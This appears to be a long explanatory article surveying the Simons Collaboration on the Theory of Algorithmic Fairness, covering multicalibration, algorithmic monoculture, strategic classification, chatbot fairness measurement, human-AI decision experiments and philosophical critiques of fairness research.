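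The earlier example shows why. Suppose a missed illness counts as 2 units of harm and treating a healthy patient counts as 1, so that treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above one third. With the original score of 20 percent, a doctor treats nobody and misses 200 illnesses, for a total of 400 units of harm. With the corrected scores, she treats the subgroup, which results in 60 unnecessary treatments and 160 missed illnesses, for a total of 380. If the harm of a missed illness is later raised to 5, the threshold falls to one sixth, and she can tell from the same scores, without retraining, that she should treat everybody.

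Roth asked how much of this guarantee a decision-maker needs. He proposed calling predictions trustworthy if the people using them do best by acting as though they were correct. That can require much less than full calibration. If the predictions are right on average among the patients treated by the doctor with a threshold of one third, and also among those she doesn't treat, she could not have done better by reversing her decision for either whole group. Roth and his co-authors showed how to make such predictions efficiently for many kinds of decisions, even when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

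Cynthia Dwork of Harvard, who helped develop individual fairness, worked on how to choose the groups. She and three co-authors looked for "scaffolding sets", small collections of groups such that a predictor multicalibrated on them is correct for individuals, not merely calibrated. They took inspiration from neural networks, whose middle layers learn useful ways of representing data. With such sets, people wouldn't have to name every group in advance, but the approach can't work for all data, because no small sample is enough to make perfect predictions in general.

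More recent work separates two sources of uncertainty in a model's forecasts. A model may forecast 50 percent because the event is like a coin toss, or because the model lacks information that would settle the matter. More data would help only in the second case, and calibration does not distinguish the two. Charlotte Peale of Stanford presented a method that does, called higher-order calibration, at the February 2026 meeting. One use, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, is deciding whether to send a query to a small model, a larger one or a human expert.

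Peale also described an equivalence between multicalibration and loss prediction, the task of forecasting how wrong a model will be. In the medical example, a model that gives everyone a 20 percent risk implies an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per patient. Someone who knows about the subgroup can correctly forecast an error of 0.28 there. After the subgroup's predicted risk is corrected to 40 percent, the model implies an error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is right, so the outside forecaster can no longer do better. Developers can therefore look for problems by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If its forecasts are more accurate than the estimates implied by the first model's predictions, the first model is not multicalibrated.

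### Does it improve on ordinary training?

A developer who already has a well-trained model may get little from multicalibration. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets and ten kinds of model, from simple decision trees to a fine-tuned language model with 90 million parameters. Correcting a model after training usually means setting aside some data, so to make the comparison fair, they trained the uncorrected models on that data too.

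Models that were well calibrated overall were also fairly well multicalibrated without further work. The corrections helped models that were initially poorly calibrated, but ordinary calibration methods, which ignore groups, sometimes worked as well. In its account of these results, *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the ordinary methods worked better on some tasks.

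*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops a theoretical reason to expect this. If a model's scores are wrong for some group, correcting them would lower its loss. A network that is large enough to represent the correction, and that has been trained to close to the lowest possible loss, should therefore have few such errors left. In contrast, the heart and fracture models at Clalit were existing formulas that nobody had trained on Clalit's patients, so one would expect corrections to help most there.

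The largest deployment suggests that industry has many such opportunities too. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe *MCGrad*, a version of multicalibration that Meta uses in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. They argue that companies had made little use of multicalibration because engineers struggled to specify the groups, the algorithms were slow, and the corrections could make a model worse. With MCGrad, engineers list only features, such as age and country. Decision trees then search for combinations of features and current scores where the predictions are off. The process repeats until the error on separate data stops falling, and if the first round doesn't help, the original model stays unchanged.

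In live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all scores by the same formula, on 24 of 27 models. On another platform with more than 120 models, it reduced overall calibration error for 86 percent of them and improved log loss, a common measure of the accuracy of probabilities, for 89 percent. These results are strong evidence that multicalibration can improve commercial predictions even where ordinary training is routine, but much weaker evidence about fairness, because they measure performance across all users. Tax and colleagues also observe that some engineers want better overall performance without having a particular group to protect.

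## From prediction to generative AI: the agenda from 2022 to 2027

Multicalibration was the collaboration's largest research thread, but Reingold's February 2024 survey also covered algorithmic monoculture, strategic learning and program obfuscation. Over successive annual meetings, the agenda widened from a single algorithm that scores people to whole markets, and then to chatbots. Many of the speakers were guests presenting their own work, so the meetings are better evidence of what interested the collaboration than of what it achieved.

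### Strategic behaviour

At the first meeting, in February 2022, Avrim Blum spoke about strategic classification, where people who know that an algorithm will evaluate them change the information it uses. College applicants might pay for test coaching, for instance. The college adjusts its rule, the applicants adjust to the new rule, and the algorithm never gets stable data to learn from.

Blum also presented two results about fairness. The first was that a fairness requirement can make predictions more accurate when the training data are biased, although researchers usually expect it to make them less accurate. Suppose men and women are equally qualified for a job, but past managers wrongly recorded half of the qualified women as unqualified. A model trained on these records will reject too many women, and requiring it to accept equal shares of men and women reduces that error. The second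 result was about hiring in stages. According to the Simons Foundation, an employer who wants the best hires that a fairness constraint allows must consider a candidate's results on every earlier test, not just the fact that she passed.

In 2023 Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems studied people who act strategically as a group. Gig workers, for example, could agree to alter their own data to influence the algorithm their platform trains on it. Hardt and his co-authors tested this with more than 2,000 training runs on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs. They found that a very small fraction of the workers could exert significant control over what the algorithm learned, a result that concerns bargaining power more than discrimination.

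### Monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as when most employers in an industry buy one CV-screening tool. A single flaw in the algorithm could then affect all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a flaw. The paper came out in the month the funding began, so the work predates the grant.

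In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own human evaluator or a vendor's algorithm, which gives every customer the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak, and the algorithm is slightly better than a human at spotting the strong one:

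| Where the strong candidate is ranked | Human evaluator | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60 percent | 65 percent |
| Second | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Last | 20 percent | 15 percent |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. They miss the strong candidate only when the algorithm ranks her last, so they hire her 85 percent of the time. With independent human evaluators, the firm that chooses first hires her 60 percent of the time. If it misses her, it hires one of the weak candidates, and the other firm's evaluator has a 70 percent chance of ranking her above the remaining one. The firms therefore hire her 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 percent of the time. The human evaluators are individually less accurate than the algorithm but do better as a pair, because the second evaluator judges the candidates independently of the first.

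Yet neither firm has any reason to give up the algorithm. Switching from a human to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the strong candidate from 44 to 47.5 percent if its competitor uses a human, and from 42.25 to 42.5 percent if its competitor uses the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it makes their hires worse on average. A much more accurate algorithm avoids this problem. In the example, one that ranked the strong candidate last only 10 percent of the time would lead to better hires than the two humans.

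Later work has made monoculture look less dangerous. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that match quality can improve drastically if firms take their competitors into account instead of naively interviewing the same top-scoring people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that the risk in that model is not grave, but leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

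Raghavan himself has reassessed the objection that a shared algorithm is unfair because it could lock the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Monoculture could still be worse for a particular group. If every available algorithm ranked all the members of some group last, sharing one would guarantee that a whole group was shut out, whereas a mixture might let some members through. But if no algorithm is that biased, only a mixture can shut out a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings. Hedden and Raghavan find the loss of independent opinions a better objection. A vendor could in principle answer it by combining many algorithms into one, though they doubt this is always practical.

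### Results with a looser connection to fairness

Rachel Lin's work on program obfuscation, which she presented in 2023, has the loosest connection to algorithmic fairness of all and is important independently of it. Cryptographers have wanted to hide the workings of software since the 1970s. The modern version of the goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell which one a given scrambled program came from. Lin, Aayush Jain and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this, assuming that three well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The Simons Foundation described the result as one of the most exciting in cryptography.

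Two topics from the 2024 meeting lie in between. Toniann Pitassi of the University of Toronto described replicable algorithms, which very probably return the same output when run on two different samples from the same population. Ordinary algorithms rarely do this. For example, two laboratories might estimate a rate as 24.6 and 25.4 percent, and rounding to the nearest 10 would give 20 and 30. If they instead round to a shared, randomly placed grid with points 10 percentage points apart, estimates that differ by 0.8 points will round to different values only 8 percent of the time. Pitassi reported that any problem learnable under differential privacy can also be learned replicably. Jessica Sorrell, a postdoctoral fellow of the collaboration, extended replicability to reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trial and error. A replicable algorithm can still discriminate, but replicability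 matters to someone whose loan application would be approved by a model trained on one sample and rejected by a model trained on another.

Guy Rothblum's subject was verifiable data analysis. In an interactive proof, a powerful computer proves to a weaker one that it has done a calculation correctly by answering a series of questions. Data analysis is harder to verify because the calculation may be right while the data are wrong or unrepresentative. According to the Simons Foundation, Rothblum showed that a verifier can check certain properties of the data using far less data, communication and time than the analysis itself, and that producing the proof takes little more work than doing the analysis. A regulator might use such a system to check a lender's claims about its error rates, but would still have to decide which rates matter.

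### Chatbots and the limits of error rates

No talk at the February 2023 meeting was about generative AI, although ChatGPT had come out two months earlier. Ashia Wilson of MIT, who was joining the collaboration, introduced the subject a year later and spent part of her talk asking the audience where researchers should direct their efforts. By 2025, the meeting's main focus was generative AI, particularly language models. This change was clearer in the organizers' choice of guests than in new theorems. Their summary identifies only one of the eight speakers, Constantinos Daskalakis, as a PI, and his talk on training image generators with corrupted data continued the collaboration's original interest in faulty data.

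One guest, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, argued that definitions such as equal error rates do not necessarily apply to chatbots, according to the Simons Foundation's *2025 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. A false positive rate requires a yes-or-no decision and some later fact that shows whether it was right. COMPAS has both, since it rates defendants and the county records new arrests. A chatbot asked for a bedtime story makes no such decision, and there is no correct story to compare its answer with. Most fairness research concerns people whom an institution is judging, whereas Kalai was interested in "first-person fairness", or fairness to the user.

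*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel, Kalai and others at OpenAI, 2024) measured this by changing users' names. The researchers took the first message of a real chat and had the model answer it as if the user had a typically female name and then a typically male one. A second language model, which was not told which answer was for which name, judged whether the pair fitted a harmful stereotype.

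Chatbots give varying answers even to the same person, so some pairs of responses will look stereotyped by chance. One prompt asked for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model suggests education to 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men, and engineering to the rest. A random pair then fits the stereotype 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the time and reverses it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time. The researchers subtracted the second figure from the first, giving 20 percentage points in this example. If names made no difference, the result would be zero.

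They applied the method to six OpenAI models, using 1.1 million prompts in 66 common tasks. On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2 percent for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and stayed below 1 percent for the others. Biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, than before it. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

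The gender results are the most convincing because the judging model's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters. For stereotypes about race, the correlation ranged from 0.75 for Asian and white names to 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The method also misses bias triggered by how people write or what they ask about, because it changes only the name. OpenAI tested its own models on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the exact study, and it has since replaced those models. But others can reuse the method, which is closer to individual fairness than to group fairness because it checks whether two people who differ only in name can expect the same range of answers.

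### People working with AI

More of the 2026 meeting dealt with what happens when a person uses an AI's advice. Natalie Collina of the University of Pennsylvania considered a doctor and an AI that each have information about a patient that the other lacks. She reported that if they repeatedly exchange and revise predictions, their combined predictions are provably better than either could make alone. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arise, but it does assume that the doctor and the AI share the goal of an accurate diagnosis.

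Collina then dropped that assumption. A drug company's AI might recommend the company's own drug too often, and a competitor's AI might do the same for its drug. Let h be the benefit to the patient and s the extra sales of the first company's drug at its competitor's expense. If the first AI maximizes h + s and the second h − s, neither is aligned with the doctor, but the average of their goals is h, which is her goal. More generally, her goal lies in the convex hull of theirs if some weighted average of their goals matches it. Collina and her co-authors proved that when providers compete under this condition, the doctor can do as well in equilibrium as if one of them were perfectly aligned with her.

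*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) also compares human survey-style responses with those of several AI personas. On every dataset, the best weighted mix of personas fitted the human responses substantially better than the best single persona. The best mix can never do worse, since it can put all its weight on one persona, so the size of the improvement matters. The theory is of little help if all the providers are biased in the same direction. For example, if they all profit when doctors prescribe more drugs, no average of their goals will remove that bias.

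Allison Koenecke of Cornell Tech presented an experiment on food stamps, the American benefit known as SNAP. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility and benefits. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see suggestions from a chatbot, whose accuracy they set at between 53 and 100 percent. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 percent of the answers right, compared with 76 percent for those whose chatbots were at least 96 percent accurate.

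The average hides a serious risk. The researchers compared answers on the 35 questions for which they had shown some people a wrong suggestion:

| Question difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75 percent right | 85 percent right | 30 percent right |
| Medium | 54 percent right | 79 percent right | 22 percent right |
| Hard | 22 percent right | 68 percent right | 13 percent right |

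Wrong suggestions did the most harm on questions that caseworkers would usually have answered correctly on their own. Yet caseworkers also ignored good advice, and even those whose chatbot was always correct got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy. More accurate chatbots would help, but caseworkers also need a way to tell when to trust them. The conditions were favourable, since nobody had to write a prompt and the researchers had selected clear suggestions. The experiment was mainly about accuracy. Its most direct test of fairness varied the imaginary client's age or gender in cases where this did not affect the correct answer, and the change made no significant difference.

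In a 2026 talk, Cynthia Dwork came closer to a formal fairness definition for language models. She and her colleagues built an AI that interviews job-seekers about their skills, because some people boast and others leave out important facts. They require a small covariance between a person's style of self-presentation and the error in that person's evaluation, so that the system does not consistently underrate modest people. They trained it with language models acting as job-seekers, so how well it works in practice depends on how closely those models resemble real job-seekers.

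The next meeting is due in February 2027. The Simons Foundation has announced eight speakers but no titles for their talks. The speakers include Jon Kleinberg, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Tatsu Hashimoto of Stanford and Simon Marshall of Google DeepMind.

### Who decides what is fair?

One can accept every theorem in algorithmic fairness and still think that the field helps unjust systems survive. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and later left the field, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that fairness research directs attention to differences between groups and away from what the state owes every defendant. He uses COMPAS as an example. If ProPublica had found that it made errors equally often for black and white defendants, courts would still have been using it to help decide whom to jail for crimes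 they might commit in future, which some philosophers consider wrong whatever the error rates.

Hiring software shows how a formal definition of fairness can lend legitimacy to a product. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. One tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf behind him. Software that scored applicants at random could pass an audit that compared groups' average scores, and applicants would still have to complete the assessment.

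Critics trace this problem to computer scientists' habit, useful elsewhere, of isolating a component and ignoring its surroundings. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this can make technical fixes ineffective or even dangerous, because whether a decision is fair depends on the people and institutions around the algorithm. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, gives the example of a college that judges everyone by the same grades and test scores but still passes on the inequality of the schools that applicants attended. He would rather reduce such inequalities before the decision, and reduce the harm to those who lose out afterwards. If a high-risk score led to help with getting to court instead of jail, for instance, the impossibility theorem would still hold, but unequal false positive rates would matter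 much less.

A definition also leaves open who has the authority to apply it. At the 2022 meeting, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked when an algorithm may use a proxy, a variable that correlates with the outcome but does not cause it, and who decides. In the Simons Foundation lecture *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?*, Barocas distinguished proxies for what one wants to predict, such as arrests standing in for crimes, from proxies for a forbidden input, such as postcode standing in for race. Measuring how strongly postcode correlates with race is not enough to decide whether a lender may use postcodes.

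Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, extended the question to generative AI in 2025. She argued that a few companies the public never authorised decide what to build and release, leaving governments and citizens to deal with the consequences. Access to a chatbot does not give people control over it. On her account, even a provably fair chatbot could lack democratic legitimacy.

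The collaboration had acknowledged part of this case from the start. In the goals for its 2022 meeting, the organizers warned that "partial models and solutions carry the risk of legitimizing discrimination". Members nevertheless think vagueness is worse. In *Formalizing Fairness*, published in Communications of the ACM, Reingold argued that a company's claim that its system is fair means very little without a definition, because a definition lets people test the claim and debate whether the definition is the right one. Aaron Roth was uneasy about the word "fairness" and expected researchers to speak instead of specific technical disparities, which would make it harder to present a narrow audit as proof of justice. Formal tools can also help people challenge a system. At the 2026 meeting, Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University explained how a formula for the best available trade-offs between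 performance and fairness could help plaintiffs who have little access to a company's model.

This is a good answer to the charge that definitions are useless, and Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent larger reforms. The monoculture research partly addresses the complaint about isolated decisions, because it models a whole market. But it still assumes that the goal is to hire the most valuable candidates.

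The question of who has the authority to decide is harder. Katrina Ligett told the Simons Foundation that she wants to make decision-makers aware of trade-offs. This works best when there is a legitimate decision-maker to inform. Irene Lo of Stanford described such a case in 2022. San Francisco's school district, a public body, set goals for a new way of assigning pupils, including diversity and short journeys. Lo's team showed how to meet them, and the district approved the policy. Using models, the team predicted that the share of minority pupils in high-poverty schools would fall from 29 to 11 percent.

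No comparable body sets the goals of a chatbot used worldwide. As a partial remedy, Frauke Kreuter of LMU Munich and the University of Maryland proposed in 2026 using decades of social surveys to make language models reflect a wider range of values. Developers could learn from surveys what different populations believe, but the companies would still decide which answers to use.
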